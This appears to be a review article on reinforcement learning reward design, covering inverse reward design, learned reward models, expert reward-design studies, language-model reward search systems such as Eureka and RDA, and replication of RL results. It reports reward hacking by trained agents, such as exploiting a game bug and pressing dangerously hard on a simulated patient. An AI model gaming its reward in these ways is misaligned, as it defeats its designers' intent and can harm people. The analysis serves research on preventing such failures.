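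Even when the robot is uncertain about the reward, it will cross a square of lava to save five steps on dirt if it plans with the average weight for lava, about −4.7. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead draw a set of likely weights and have the robot evaluate each square using the worst of them, which is −10 for lava, so it takes the longer way. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows the same effect with a reward inferred from demonstrations. A planner using the average reward valued a route through an unknown tile at 8.0 and a detour at 5.2. When it subtracted two standard deviations for uncertainty, the direct route's value fell to 2.7 and the planner chose the detour.

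Rewards have no natural zero, which complicates planning for the worst case. If every candidate reward function gives some action a value of exactly zero, the robot will pick that action unless another is better under all the candidates. The researchers had to choose a reference point, and the average of what the robot would have encountered in training worked best.

### The Lavaland experiment

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on grid maps. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and 5% of the squares on the test maps were lava. They counted how often the robot entered lava.

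In one version, the robot could recognise lava but the designer had never considered it. In another, two sensors agreed on all the training terrain, but lava registered as grass on one sensor and as the target on the other. A robot that followed the proxy literally might head for the lava, while the cautious robot went to a target on which both sensors agreed. The method reliably avoided both kinds of failure.

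In a harder version, the robot received 50 numbers for each square instead of a terrain label. When the designer's reward was a linear formula fitted to these numbers, the results were about as good as in the simple versions. When the designer first trained a classifier for dirt, grass and target and then based the reward on its output, every method did much worse. The classifier had no category for lava, so it often labelled at least one lava square as a target.

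The cautious robot would also avoid a pot of gold if the designer hadn't mentioned gold. The researchers suggest having it use its uncertainty to ask the designer questions. The method also needs a set of candidate rewards that includes something close to the true one. Scoring these candidates requires solving many planning problems, which is feasible on a small grid but much harder elsewhere. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) keeps the idea of planning for several possible rewards, but trains the policy against a whole set of proxies that correlate with the true reward.

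### Learned rewards that fail new policies

Designers can also learn a reward from pairs of recorded stretches of behaviour, as Tessler and Mannor did to offset discounting. A person or program picks the better stretch of each pair, and the network that learns from these choices is called a reward model. The usual assumption is that the probability of preferring stretch 1 to stretch 2 is

1 / (1 + exp(−(R₁ − R₂)))

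where R₁ and R₂ are their total rewards, so a lead of 2 points wins 88% of the time. The policy trains on the learned reward, produces new behaviour for comparison, and the cycle repeats.

Researchers usually judge a learned reward model by the policy trained alongside it. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) instead froze the reward model and trained a new policy on it from scratch. If the model had captured the task, the new policy should have done about as well as the original.

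On HalfCheetah, they collected 2,000 comparisons per run, made by a program that knew the true reward. They varied only how long the original policy trained between rounds of comparison, so its total training ranged from 1 million to 8 million steps. For each setting, they learned ten reward models and trained five new policies on each. With more training, the original policies scored higher on the true reward, but the new policies scored lower. A researcher who checked only the original policy would have concluded that longer runs produced better reward models.

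The likely reason is a change in the training data. A policy that trains longer between rounds soon performs well, so most comparisons are between two stretches of good behaviour. The reward model therefore gets few examples of the poor behaviour a new policy starts with, or of the progress from poor to good. McKinney and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis, supported by plots of the comparisons from two of the runs.

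They could examine the fault directly in a 20 × 20 grid divided into two rooms, where the agent should stay in the inner room. The original policy spent most of its time there, so the comparisons contained little about the outer room, and the reward model sometimes gave outer-room squares very high values by accident. A new policy that maximised the learned reward went to those squares. The researchers calculated this policy directly from the learned reward instead of training it, so poor exploration can't explain the failure.

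Averaging five reward models, each fitted to a different resampling of the data, removed the problem in this grid. The models predict similar rewards where they have data, but their errors differ elsewhere, so averaging shrinks the accidental peaks. With the average, every new policy did at least as well as its original. With a single model, some did better, but almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. Averaging hardly changed the original policy's score.

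The effect of longer training may be limited to certain tasks. In a 10 × 10 grid, longer training did not make new policies worse, although, by a separate measure, the learned reward drifted away from the true one.

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, ran the same check on a different kind of learned reward, the designer's proxy plus a learned correction. In each round, a program compares behaviour from the policy trained on the current reward with behaviour from a reference policy, such as one that imitates human drivers. The correction mainly lowers the reward for behaviour that the proxy rewarded too highly.

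New policies trained on the repaired rewards came close to the best achievable true reward in the traffic, COVID and glucose simulators. Comparing against a reference policy in every round may have helped, because the data then always included behaviour unlike the current policy's. But when Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained the glucose policy for much longer than they had during the repair, its performance deteriorated. They advise training a new policy for the same number of steps as in the repair. A designer therefore can't safely use the repaired reward with a stronger optimiser without checking it again. These results come from three seeds.

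### The choice of errors and of the true reward

These experiments can identify a cause more firmly than case reports can. Laidlaw and colleagues' traffic agent did well when trained on the true reward, so the algorithm could learn good driving. The proxy reward therefore caused the bad driving, not a learning failure like the one in HalfCheetah.

Because the researchers picked the proxies to study reward hacking, finding that five of the nine were harmful doesn't show how often designers go wrong in practice. Some recent experiments introduce the fault even more directly. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) adds false sources of reward to simulated robot tasks to imitate tampering or broken sensors. In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026), a hand-written policy that hides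 dirt earns a proxy reward of 24.0 and a true reward of 0.0, while a policy that puts it in the bin earns 23.9 and 3.6. The comparison confirms that the loophole exists, but the researchers built it, and the proxy rewards are too close to indicate which behaviour an agent would learn.

In Riverraid, some of Pan and colleagues' agents also found a bug that wasn't among the nine errors the researchers had set out to study. The bug stops the plane at the start of a level while the game continues, so the agents earned a high reward for surviving without shooting.

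The comparisons used to learn and repair rewards were also artificial. Programs generated them from the true reward, with random errors that followed the formula the reward model assumed. People may make systematic mistakes that the formula doesn't describe, and the reward model could learn those mistakes as part of the goal.

Experimenters choose even the true reward. In Pan and colleagues' glucose task, the proxy was the patient's health risk and the true reward was the cost of treatment, from the viewpoint of a patient who can't afford much insulin. They priced an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so preventing one visit pays for about 4,200 units. Larger networks lowered the health risk but used so much insulin that the total cost rose, which the researchers counted as a failure. Later experiments by Laidlaw and colleagues and by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues made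 health the true reward and used a proxy that gives priority to saving money, so a policy that protects the patient at high cost counts as a success.

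## Studies of how experts and language models design rewards

Experiments with deliberately faulty rewards don't show how often designers write faulty rewards by accident. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues gave 30 people trained in reinforcement learning the same small task and examined every reward each person tried. More than half of the final rewards failed to express the task. Other researchers have used language models to design rewards. These models can write and test dozens of rewards for a task without a person's help.

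### Trial and error

Booth and colleagues also surveyed 24 expert practitioners about the last reward each had designed. Of these, 92% had used trial and error, training an agent on a reward and then changing the reward until the agent did well enough. In the same year, Knox and colleagues reviewed research on self-driving cars, and every publication they surveyed reported trial-and-error reward design.

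Sutton and Barto's standard textbook advises designers to use the reward to state what the agent should achieve, not how to achieve it. Booth and colleagues point out that one of the book's own examples departs from this advice by adding a bonus for exploring. Practitioners also depart from it to help agents learn. But a designer who adjusts a reward until one agent succeeds may be fitting the reward to that agent. The designer doesn't learn from this process whether another algorithm could learn from the reward, or whether the reward still describes the task.

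### The Hungry Thirsty grid

To study both problems, Booth and colleagues modified Hungry Thirsty, one of the grids in which Singh and colleagues had searched for optimal rewards. Food lies in one corner and water in another, with walls between some squares. At each of 200 steps, the agent moves one square, tries to eat or tries to drink. It can eat only at the food and only when it isn't thirsty, and it is hungry unless it has just eaten. At each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty, and it stays thirsty until it drinks at the water. The task metric is the number of steps on which the agent isn't hungry.

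A reward consists of four numbers, one each for being hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, and neither. The task metric corresponds to the reward (0, 0, 1, 1), in that order. An agent that maximises it eats for as long as it can, fetches water when it gets thirsty and returns to the food. A designer can't reward the agent for being in a particular place, but can encourage drinking by making "only hungry" worth more than "hungry and thirsty".

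### Reward overfitting

A reward is overfit if it works unusually well for the agent it was tuned on and worse for others. Booth and colleagues define this in terms of learning contexts, where a context is an algorithm with its settings and an environment. Let M(r, D) be the average task metric of agents trained on reward r in a set of contexts D. A reward r₁ is overfit to a small set D₁, taken from a larger set D, if there is another reward r₂ for which

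M(r₁, D₁) > M(r₂, D₁) but M(r₁, D) < M(r₂, D)

The definition is based on overfitting in supervised learning, where a model fits its training examples better than another model does but predicts new examples worse. The definition is easy to satisfy because one better alternative is enough, so it is more useful to ask how strongly the best reward depends on the context.

The researchers gave each of the four numbers one of nine values between −1 and 1. They removed rewards that obviously favoured standing at the water, which left 5,196. They trained a Q-learning agent ten times on each reward, for 2,000 episodes each time, and repeated this with different discount factors and learning rates. The score was the total number of steps without hunger over all of training, so a slow learner scored badly even if it ended up with a good policy.

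With the reward (−1, −1, −1, 0.1), the results depended heavily on the discount factor γ. In 1,000 further runs at each value, the agent was free of hunger for about 24% of all training steps with γ = 0.8 but only 3% with γ = 0.99. Booth and colleagues don't explain this case. One plausible reason is that a reward of −1 at every step adds up to −5 with γ = 0.8 and −100 with γ = 0.99, so the agent has to change its estimates much more at the higher value before they are accurate.

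Neural-network algorithms take minutes to train, so the researchers used only 107 rewards for these, all from participants in their study and all correct for the task in the easier layouts. They compared PPO, Q-learning, DDQN (a variant of DQN) and A2C (advantage actor-critic, a policy-gradient method). For each pair of contexts, they ranked the rewards by score in each and calculated Kendall's rank correlation between the two rankings. Leaving ties aside, this is the share of pairs of rewards that the two rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders.

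| Rewards | Contexts compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 5,196 | γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.8 | 0.07 |
| 5,196 | γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.5 | 0.04 |
| 5,196 | γ = 0.8 and γ = 0.5 | 0.12 |
| 5,196 | Learning rates 0.25 and 0.05 | 0.11 |
| 107 | PPO and A2C | 0.25 |
| 107 | PPO and Q-learning | 0.13 |
| 107 | The other four pairs of algorithms | −0.08 to −0.01 |

A correlation of 0.07 means that about 53.5% of pairs keep their order, which is little better than the 50% expected by chance. The correlations across discount factors may be low because changing γ changes which behaviour is best, how easily the agent learns, or both. The algorithm comparisons are more relevant to practice, since real designers wrote those rewards. The rankings under PPO and A2C, both policy-gradient methods, were the most similar, and for both algorithms the best of the 107 rewards was the task metric itself.

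Chance must account for some of the disagreement, because each ranking is based on ten runs per reward. In the first ten runs with (−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1), DDQN agents averaged 232,055 steps without hunger and A2C agents averaged 107. In 30 further runs, the averages were about 139,000 and 15,000. The difference was real, but it shrank by almost half. Differences chosen for being striking usually shrink when the experiment is repeated. A rank correlation between two repeats of the same context would show how much of the disagreement is due to chance.

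Overfitting can mislead researchers who compare algorithms. Suppose researchers tune a reward while developing an algorithm with a new component, then remove the component to measure how much it helps. The score may drop because the component was useful, or only because the reward was tuned to the complete version. Booth and colleagues therefore recommend using two versions of the reward, one that defines the task and stays fixed for evaluation, and another that researchers tune separately for each algorithm.

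### Thirty experts

The 30 participants came from four research universities in the United States. Seventeen were PhD students, seven were advanced undergraduates, five were research master's students and one was a postdoctoral researcher. Participants counted as experts if they had passed an in-depth course on reinforcement learning, so they were less experienced than people usually called experts.

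Each participant had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings, and had to train at least three agents while thinking aloud. They received $40, and the ten whose submissions produced the best agents got another $10. The first 12 struggled with a 6 × 6 grid, so the researchers gave the other 18 a 4 × 4 grid.

All the available algorithms could learn from the reward (0, 0, 1, 1), so shaping was unnecessary. Yet 97% of participants shaped their reward. They tried 4.1 different rewards on average, and only two participants kept the same one throughout.

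Booth and colleagues checked whether each submitted reward expressed the task by calculating the best policy for that reward and comparing the time this policy spent without hunger with the best achievable. They used value iteration, which works from the known rules of the grid rather than by trial and error, so bad luck in training can't explain a failure. Of the 30 rewards, 25 passed when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 passed when they were in opposite corners. The other 16 (53%) failed to encode the task, even though the researchers had asked for a reward that would work in every layout.

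At least 11 participants had therefore written a reward that was right for an easy layout but wrong for a hard one. The food and water moved to new corners each time a participant trained an agent, so someone who trained only a few agents may never have seen the hardest layout. Booth and colleagues see this as support for inverse reward design, which doesn't treat a written reward as the literal goal.

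The researchers also report that 15 (68%) of the 22 experts who tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in the easier layouts overfit their rewards. They retrained agents on every reward each person had tried, using DDQN, PPO and A2C with standard settings. They counted a person as having overfit if any discarded reward beat the final choice by at least 20,000 steps without hunger under any of the three algorithms. One participant discarded (−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 1), which scored 138,092 with DDQN, and submitted (−5, 15, 5, 100), which scored 1,031.

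The evidence for the 68% figure is weaker than for the 53% figure. A margin of 20,000 steps over 5,000 episodes is only 4 steps per episode, and each participant's final choice had to hold up against several alternatives under three algorithms. Given how much the averages varied between batches of runs in the DDQN example, luck could have produced some of the 15 cases. The test also excludes the algorithm and settings the participant had chosen, so it shows that a discarded reward did better under other conditions, but not that the final reward did better under the participant's own.

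### Judging each step on its own

Booth and colleagues concluded from the recordings that most invalid rewards came from the same mistake. In 83% of the sessions, the participant scored each situation by how good it was. For example, being neither hungry nor thirsty gets 1, being both gets −1, and the other situations get numbers in between. But the agent maximises the sum of rewards over the whole episode, so a mediocre situation that it can stay in indefinitely may be worth more than an excellent one that is hard to reach.

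One participant submitted (−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1). With these rewards, an agent that stands at the water and drinks forever earns 0.5 at every step without eating, even though the ranking looks sensible. To see when this beats fetching food, suppose for simplicity that thirst always returns ten steps after the agent leaves the water. On the 4 × 4 grid, the food is 3 steps away in the easiest layout and 9 in the hardest.

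| Part of the trip | Food 3 steps away | Food 9 steps away |
|---|---|---|
| Walk to the food, hungry | 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 | 9 × 0.5 = 4.5 |
| Eat until thirsty | 7 × 1 = 7 | 1 × 1 = 1 |
| Walk back, hungry and thirsty | 3 × (−0.05) = −0.15 | 9 × (−0.05) = −0.45 |
| Average reward per step | 8.35 / 13 = 0.64 | 5.05 / 19 = 0.27 |
| Average for staying at the water | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The agent can be expected to fetch food when it is nearby but never when it is distant. With thirst arriving at random, Booth and colleagues also found the reward valid when food and water are in adjacent corners and invalid when they are in opposite corners. Reducing the reward for being hungry but not thirsty from 0.5 to 0 would remove the attraction of the water. The participant had seen the danger, remarking during the session that a positive reward for that state was "not the way to go". Only 30% of participants mentioned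 rewards adding up.

Knox and Stone had observed the same habit of judging situations one at a time in 2015, among untrained people who taught agents through feedback. But the explanation for the experts' failures is based on what they said while working. Far more participants showed the habit than submitted an invalid reward, so it doesn't always cause a failure. Nobody has yet tested whether designers who are taught to add up the rewards make fewer mistakes. The results also come from one small grid, and the designers knew the exact task metric from the start. In most real tasks, they would also have to choose the metric.

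### Deriving a reward from comparisons

One way to avoid the mistake is to ask people about whole outcomes and let a program work out the reward from their answers. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) proposes such a procedure for people who aren't experts in reinforcement learning.

The designer lists objectives and asks why each one matters until reaching fundamental objectives, which are valuable in themselves. For a car, avoiding traffic matters because it saves time, and avoiding tolls matters because it saves money. The designer then chooses a measure for each fundamental objective, such as trip duration in seconds, cost in dollars, or peak acceleration as a stand-in for the risk of collision.

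Such a list usually contains more variables than the reward needs, because some of them cause others. Shi and Knox draw the causal links as a graph and count a variable as covered if it is in the reward or if all of its direct causes are covered. A standard algorithm then finds the set of variables that costs least to measure and covers everything the designer cares about. For example, if passenger comfort depends only on jerky movement and cabin temperature, which are both cheap to measure, the reward can include these two and leave out an expensive passenger survey. This works only if the graph is complete. If passengers also dislike driving close to lorries, an agent could drive close to them smoothly and at a pleasant temperature without losing any reward.

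The last step sets the weights, which determine how much of one outcome is worth giving up for another. If someone would pay $4 to save ten minutes, a minute is worth at least 40 cents to them. If they wouldn't pay $8, it is worth less than 80 cents, and the next question should be whether they would pay $6. Each answer halves the remaining range. With several weights, the program asks the person to compare invented trips, chosen so that the answer rules out about half of the possible weights. The number of questions grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights.

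People who compare two complete trips judge the totals, which the agent will maximise. However, Shi and Knox report no experiments, and the procedure assumes that the person always answers correctly. A single wrong answer would permanently exclude the right weights.

### Checking a reward before training

A designer could catch a bad reward early by checking whether it ranks behaviours the way the designer does. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) use a check of this kind, the trajectory alignment coefficient, in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL without Environment Sampling*. They rank 500 recorded episodes by total reward, once under the true reward and once under the candidate, and calculate Kendall's correlation between the two rankings. A value of 1 means the orders are the same, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

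They applied it to rewards that the language model Gemini 3 wrote for the COVID, glucose and traffic simulators that Pan and colleagues had used. The model often wrote rewards that ranked the episodes badly, even when given a very detailed description of the goal. In the glucose task, when the true reward put the patient's health first, the model's rewards averaged 0.16 with no description, 0.27 with a description that a careful person might write, and 0.21 with one based on the true reward's code. Each average comes from three runs, so the differences between them mean little.

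The researchers' own method separates the choice of what to measure from the choice of weights. Two copies of the model hold a structured conversation, one as a person with a stake in the outcome and the other as a facilitator, and agree on a few measurable features, such as the share of the population that is critically ill. The program then invents pairs of outcomes described by their totals on these features. The model picks the better outcome in each pair, and the program fits weights to its choices. With the same realistic description in the glucose task, the method raised the average score from 0.27 to 0.85. It also did better than having the model write the reward directly in most of the other tests, though not in one of the traffic tasks.

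Comparing totals may have helped the model for the same reason it should help people, but the method also changes how the features are chosen, so the experiment doesn't isolate the cause of the improvement. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues haven't yet tried the method with human judges, who might find the invented outcomes hard to compare, especially since some are physically impossible.

A candidate reward could also rank all 500 episodes correctly and still have a loophole. The episodes came from agents that were training on the true reward, so they may include few of the tricks an agent would discover while training on the candidate. Simpler checks can be almost useless. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports a test that rejected any reward that scored a random policy at least as high as an expert one. It rejected none of roughly 600 candidates written by a language model.

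### Automated search, from Eureka to RDA

Eureka, which Ma and colleagues introduced in 2023, hands the whole trial-and-error loop to a language model.

1. The model reads a description of the task and the simulator's source code, and writes several rewards as short programs.
2. A standard algorithm trains a policy on each reward.
3. The system measures how well each policy does the task and keeps the reward that produced the best one.
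4. The model receives this reward, the score and a record of how each part of the reward changed during training, and writes a new batch.

In one such run, reported in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, the model wrote eight reward programs to train a robot arm to press a button. All eight ran without errors, but the best produced a policy with an 89% success rate, and the worst produced a policy that never succeeded. The loop is a practical approach to the optimal reward problem because it evaluates a reward by what the trained agent does.

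Later systems changed the search. REvolve keeps a population of rewards and combines parts of the good ones. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RF-Agent*, argue that Eureka commits too early to the current best reward and forgets most of what it has tried. Their system stores every reward in a tree, in which each branch is a series of revisions. It chooses where to continue by adding up two quantities:

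value + λ·(√(2·ln(N_parent + 1)/N) + s)

The value reflects the scores of a reward and its descendants, scaled to between 0 and 1. N counts how often the search has visited the reward, N_parent counts visits to the reward it was revised from, and s is the language model's estimate of whether the reward could produce an expert. If the parent has 20 visits, the square root is 2.5 for a reward visited once and 0.8 for one visited ten times, so the search is more likely to return to branches it has rarely visited. The factor λ shrinks as the search goes on, so the search increasingly favours rewards that have worked. Starting from the chosen reward, the model changes its structure, adjusts its weights, borrows parts from successful rewards elsewhere in the tree, reviews the history of the branch or tries something deliberately different. Gao and colleagues report better results than earlier systems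 on 17 simulated tasks.

All these searches can produce a policy that reaches the goal in the wrong way, because a success rate doesn't measure how the agent succeeded. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a simulated humanoid that had to walk up to a package, stand behind it and push it to a target while keeping contact. When trained with a reward from Eureka, the humanoid threw the package instead.

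The RDA system uses a model that can interpret images. The model divides the instruction into subtasks, analyzes recordings of each trained policy and scores every subtask. In one run, the humanoid leaned on the package with its body instead of using its hands. The model identified the weak hand contact and rewrote the reward function, multiplying the reward term for moving the package forward by the contact level of whichever hand was touching it less. Pushing with only the body or one hand then earned no reward for forward movement.

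Lee and colleagues compared the systems on 12 tabletop tasks and four humanoid tasks, with three runs per task. They used another language model to rate, from videos, how well each policy followed the instruction.

| Reward | Tabletop: followed instruction | Tabletop: success | Humanoid: followed instruction | Humanoid: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense reward written by people | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
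| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.47 | Slightly above RDA |
| RDA | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.42 |

The rewards from both systems did better than those people had written for these benchmarks. On the humanoid tasks, RDA followed instructions much more closely than Eureka but succeeded slightly less often. The measure of instruction-following may favour RDA, however, because one video-judging model guided its search and another graded the result. If both models miss the same fault, the search can exploit it without lowering the grade. The hovering hand described by Krakovna and colleagues fooled human judges in this way by appearing to grasp an object.

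### The BIRD benchmark

Each new system came with its own tasks, language model and training settings, so the published results can't show which ideas work. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, from researchers at the University of Edinburgh and Anthropic, introduced BIRD, a test bed that rebuilds 14 published methods from shared parts. The researchers compared six of these methods on up to 21 simulated robot tasks. The same language model wrote every reward, and all methods used the same learning algorithm on a given task. Each search trained 40 policies, except CARD's, which trained four.

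REvolve did best on three of the four groups of tasks, but RDA beat it on the humanoid tasks. None of the other methods consistently beat another by more than the margin of error. RF-Agent's tree search therefore showed no clear advantage over Eureka's simpler search, although RF-Agent ran for only five rounds in this comparison and its designers had used 11. REvolve and Eureka also ran with half their usual number of rewards per round.

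To find out what drives performance, the researchers switched 30 design choices on one at a time in Eureka, RDA and CARD, using nine tasks and five runs per setting. Most had small or unclear effects, including several that the researchers had invented themselves. Four clearly helped:

- Evaluate the saved policy that earned the most under the candidate's own reward, not the last one saved.
- Give the language model a summary of the results.
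- Rank rewards by task success.
- Show the model the last four turns of the exchange.

The researchers call an effect clear when its 95% interval excludes zero. Even if none of the 30 choices had any effect, we would expect zero or one of them to look helpful by chance, so one of the four that looked helpful may be a false positive.

The researchers then combined several simple choices. Starting from RDA, they tried 24 versions on four tasks and stopped when one, ERA-U, beat RDA by 0.21 in success rate. ERA-U never uses the benchmark's score while it searches for a reward, but the researchers used success rates to choose between the 24 versions, so its design still depends partly on a known task metric. A second version, ERA-S, ranks rewards with the benchmark's own reward or success signal. ERA-S came first and ERA-U second over all the tasks, and excluding the tasks used in development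 did not change this order.

Later rounds of revision helped less, probably because the model mostly adjusted weights in them. Revision also didn't make the rewards more like the ones supplied with the benchmarks. The researchers measured this with EPIC, a distance between rewards that ignores potential-based shaping. On one set of ten arm tasks, the average distance from the supplied rewards rose slightly over five rounds for every method they measured, and a reward's distance was almost useless for predicting its policy's score. This fits the theory of optimal rewards.

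These searches can also overfit in the sense Booth and colleagues defined. Each search selects the reward that works best with one algorithm, and that reward may do badly with another. The BIRD researchers chose a modest algorithm for the arm tasks because a stronger one solved several of them with almost any reasonable reward. Some of the gain from better reward design could therefore disappear when the learning algorithm improves.

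### What the scores leave out

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* tested whether high scores meant good behaviour by having two of its researchers watch 257 clips of trained policies. They rated how fully each policy completed the task and how natural its behaviour looked, meaning how close it came to what they would expect. They didn't know which method had produced each clip, but they knew the purpose of the study.

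| Tasks | Correlation between completion ratings and benchmark score |
|---|---|
| Robot arm at a table (Meta-World) | 0.78 |
| Simple simulated robots (MuJoCo) | 0.57 |
| Robot assisting a patient (Assistax) | 0.36 |
| Humanoid walking and crawling (HumanoidBench) | 0.26 |

Nine of the 67 policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward but looked unnatural to the raters, and all nine came from the humanoid tasks. However, 70 of the 73 naturalness ratings for these tasks were the lowest possible, and the policies that earned little reward looked just as strange. The nine policies therefore don't show that pursuing a higher reward made the movement worse.

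A low correlation can also mean the human rater is wrong. Raters can't see how hard a robot is pressing, and in many of the patient clips they couldn't tell whether the tool was touching the person. Their completion ratings for those clips averaged 0.45, while the benchmark scores averaged 0.24. Models that judge videos have similar trouble. On high-scoring policies, the model's ratings differed from the benchmark score by about 0.42 on average, compared with 0.23 for the human raters. A search guided by such a model would get its least reliable feedback when the policies are already good.

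Automated search addresses one of the problems that Booth and colleagues found. About half of their experts wrote an invalid reward even though they had a correct task metric. A system that trains 40 policies and compares them on that metric will discard a reward that makes the agent stand at the water, whether or not the language model can identify why it fails. But the search depends on the metric, so an error in the metric will affect the behaviour it selects.

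Replacing the metric with human judgement doesn't fully solve the problem, because people disagree about what they want. The two BIRD raters' scores correlated at 0.83 for completion but only 0.54 for naturalness. The raters were researchers on the same project, so they probably shared more assumptions than two strangers would. A designer who wants natural movement would have to decide whose judgement to use.

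Some faults are much less debatable. One policy trained to scratch a patient's itch earned at least 75% of the benchmark's reward, even though it once pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, about the weight of 300 kilograms. The reward already included terms for contact force. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, so a brief but dangerous push may reduce the total only slightly unless the designer makes the penalty very large.

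## Replication studies: seeds, reward scale and code

An automated search keeps or discards a reward according to how well a policy trained on it performs. Researchers also use training runs to compare algorithms. Both comparisons rely on the assumption that a second run with the same reward and code would give much the same result. Since 2017, researchers have tested this assumption by repeating runs many times and changing one detail at a time.

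### Ten runs of one algorithm

Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, trained simulated robots with TRPO, PPO, DDPG and ACKTR, an actor-critic method that also limits the size of each policy update. They normally averaged results over five seeds and kept every setting at its default except the one they were testing.

In the best-known test from "Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters", Henderson et al. trained TRPO ten times on HalfCheetah, changing only the random seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group's learning curves. The two averages were far apart, and a t-test gave a p-value of 0.0016. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if there is no real difference. Both groups used the same algorithm, so a researcher who had labelled one group "new algorithm" would have reported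 an improvement that didn't exist.

One split can't show how often this happens. There are 126 ways to divide ten runs into two groups of five, and if the test works as intended, about six of them should come out significant at the usual 5% level. The exact p-value also deserves little weight, because it summarises whole learning curves, and a run that gets ahead early tends to stay ahead.

Common practice at the time made such mistakes likely. Henderson and colleagues listed the number of runs behind the results in seven well-known papers. No paper used more than nine runs, and two averaged only their best runs.

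### What five runs can miss

Suppose 30% of training runs fail, as three of ten did when Irpan trained his pendulum agent. The probability that five runs include no failure is

0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17

so about one paper in six would show a method that always works. With ten runs the probability drops to 3%. If researchers train five agents and report the best three, it rises to 84%, because they need only three successes.

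Failed runs also distort comparisons. If a successful run scores 1,000 and a failed one scores 0, two groups that each train the same algorithm five times will get averages at least 400 points apart about 30% of the time.

Ten runs are too few to measure a failure rate precisely. Three failures in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Irpan found a similar case in a published plot of TRPO on a version of HalfCheetah with a sparser reward. The lower quartile of the ten runs was close to zero, so about a quarter of them had failed.

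Random failures make programming errors harder to find. Irpan expected to reproduce one published algorithm in two or three weeks, but it took six because of several bugs. He writes that if his supervised-learning code did no better than chance 30% of the time, he would be confident that it had a bug. When a reinforcement learning run fails, the cause could be a bug, a bad setting or bad luck. Suppose that 30% of runs fail if the code is correct, that every run fails if it has a bug, and that a programmer initially thinks the two cases equally likely. After one failed run, the probability of a bug is 1/(1 + 0.3), or 77%. After three failed runs in a row, it is 97%.

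Reward designers face the same uncertainty. If they train one agent per reward and 30% of runs fail by chance, they will discard 30% of their good rewards.

### Reward scale

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number multiplies every return by that number, so the ranking of policies stays the same. In theory, a designer should therefore be able to measure reward in any unit. Clipping rewards, by contrast, can change which policy is best.

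Several papers had multiplied rewards by 0.1 to make DDPG work better. Henderson and colleagues tried a range of multipliers on HalfCheetah and Hopper. On HalfCheetah, DDPG failed to learn when the multiplier was below 0.01. Multipliers of 1 and 10 often worked well, but the effect differed between the two robots and changed when the researchers added layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network. They took this as a sign that the sensitivity to reward scale comes from training deep networks by gradient descent.

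Reward scale probably matters partly because a network starts with random errors whose size doesn't depend on the reward. Suppose a robot earns about 5 points per step. With γ = 0.995, the discount factor in these experiments, the return is about 5/0.005 = 1,000, and an action that is 1% better adds 10. If the designer multiplies the rewards by 0.001, the same action adds only 0.01. A random error of 0.1 in the critic's estimates is negligible compared with 10, but it is ten times as large as 0.01. The actor will then follow the critic's errors, and the agent will collect its next data with a policy that is close to random.

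Other parts of the training loss don't scale with the reward either. The DDPG critic in these experiments had a penalty on large weights. Multiplying the rewards by 0.01 makes the squared prediction errors 10,000 times smaller but leaves the penalty on any given set of weights unchanged, so training may do more to keep the weights small than to make the predictions accurate. Very large rewards make the updates too big, as van Hasselt and colleagues worked out for Atari.

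Adding a bonus usually changes the scale of the reward as well as its content. If the agent then learns faster, the bonus may have guided it, or the larger numbers may just have suited the network. To tell these apart, the designer can also train an agent on the original reward, scaled up to about the size of the new one.

### Network size and code

The biggest change in results in the study came from changing the size of PPO's policy network. Henderson and colleagues replaced the default network, which had two layers of 64 units, with one that had layers of 400 and 300 units, a size that other papers had used. The average score fell from 2,790 to 61 on Hopper and from 2,201 to −1,180 on HalfCheetah.

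The same change raised the original TRPO code's score on Hopper from 2,674 to 2,980 and DDPG's score on HalfCheetah from 4,198 to 5,579, so larger networks are not bad in general. Enlarging PPO's value network instead of its policy network barely changed its Hopper score.

Large PPO updates explain much of the collapse. With the larger policy network, each update changed the action probabilities about 34 times as much, as measured by KL divergence, which quantifies the difference between two probability distributions. PPO's clipping removes the incentive for large changes but doesn't prevent them. Henderson and colleagues suggest that the larger network may need a different clipping limit or learning rate. The score of 61 therefore came from a large network with settings chosen for a small one. Almost any new method could look good against that baseline.

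The researchers also tested different public implementations of the same algorithms, using the same settings where the code allowed. They averaged the scores over five seeds.

| Algorithm and code | Hopper | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
| TRPO, original code | 2,674 | 1,939 |
| TRPO, rllab | 1,303 | 834 |
| TRPO, OpenAI Baselines | 2,828 | 205 |
| DDPG, OpenAI Baselines | 1,632 | 4,198 |
| DDPG, rllab++ | 593 | 2,771 |
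| DDPG, rllab | 749 | 1,573 |

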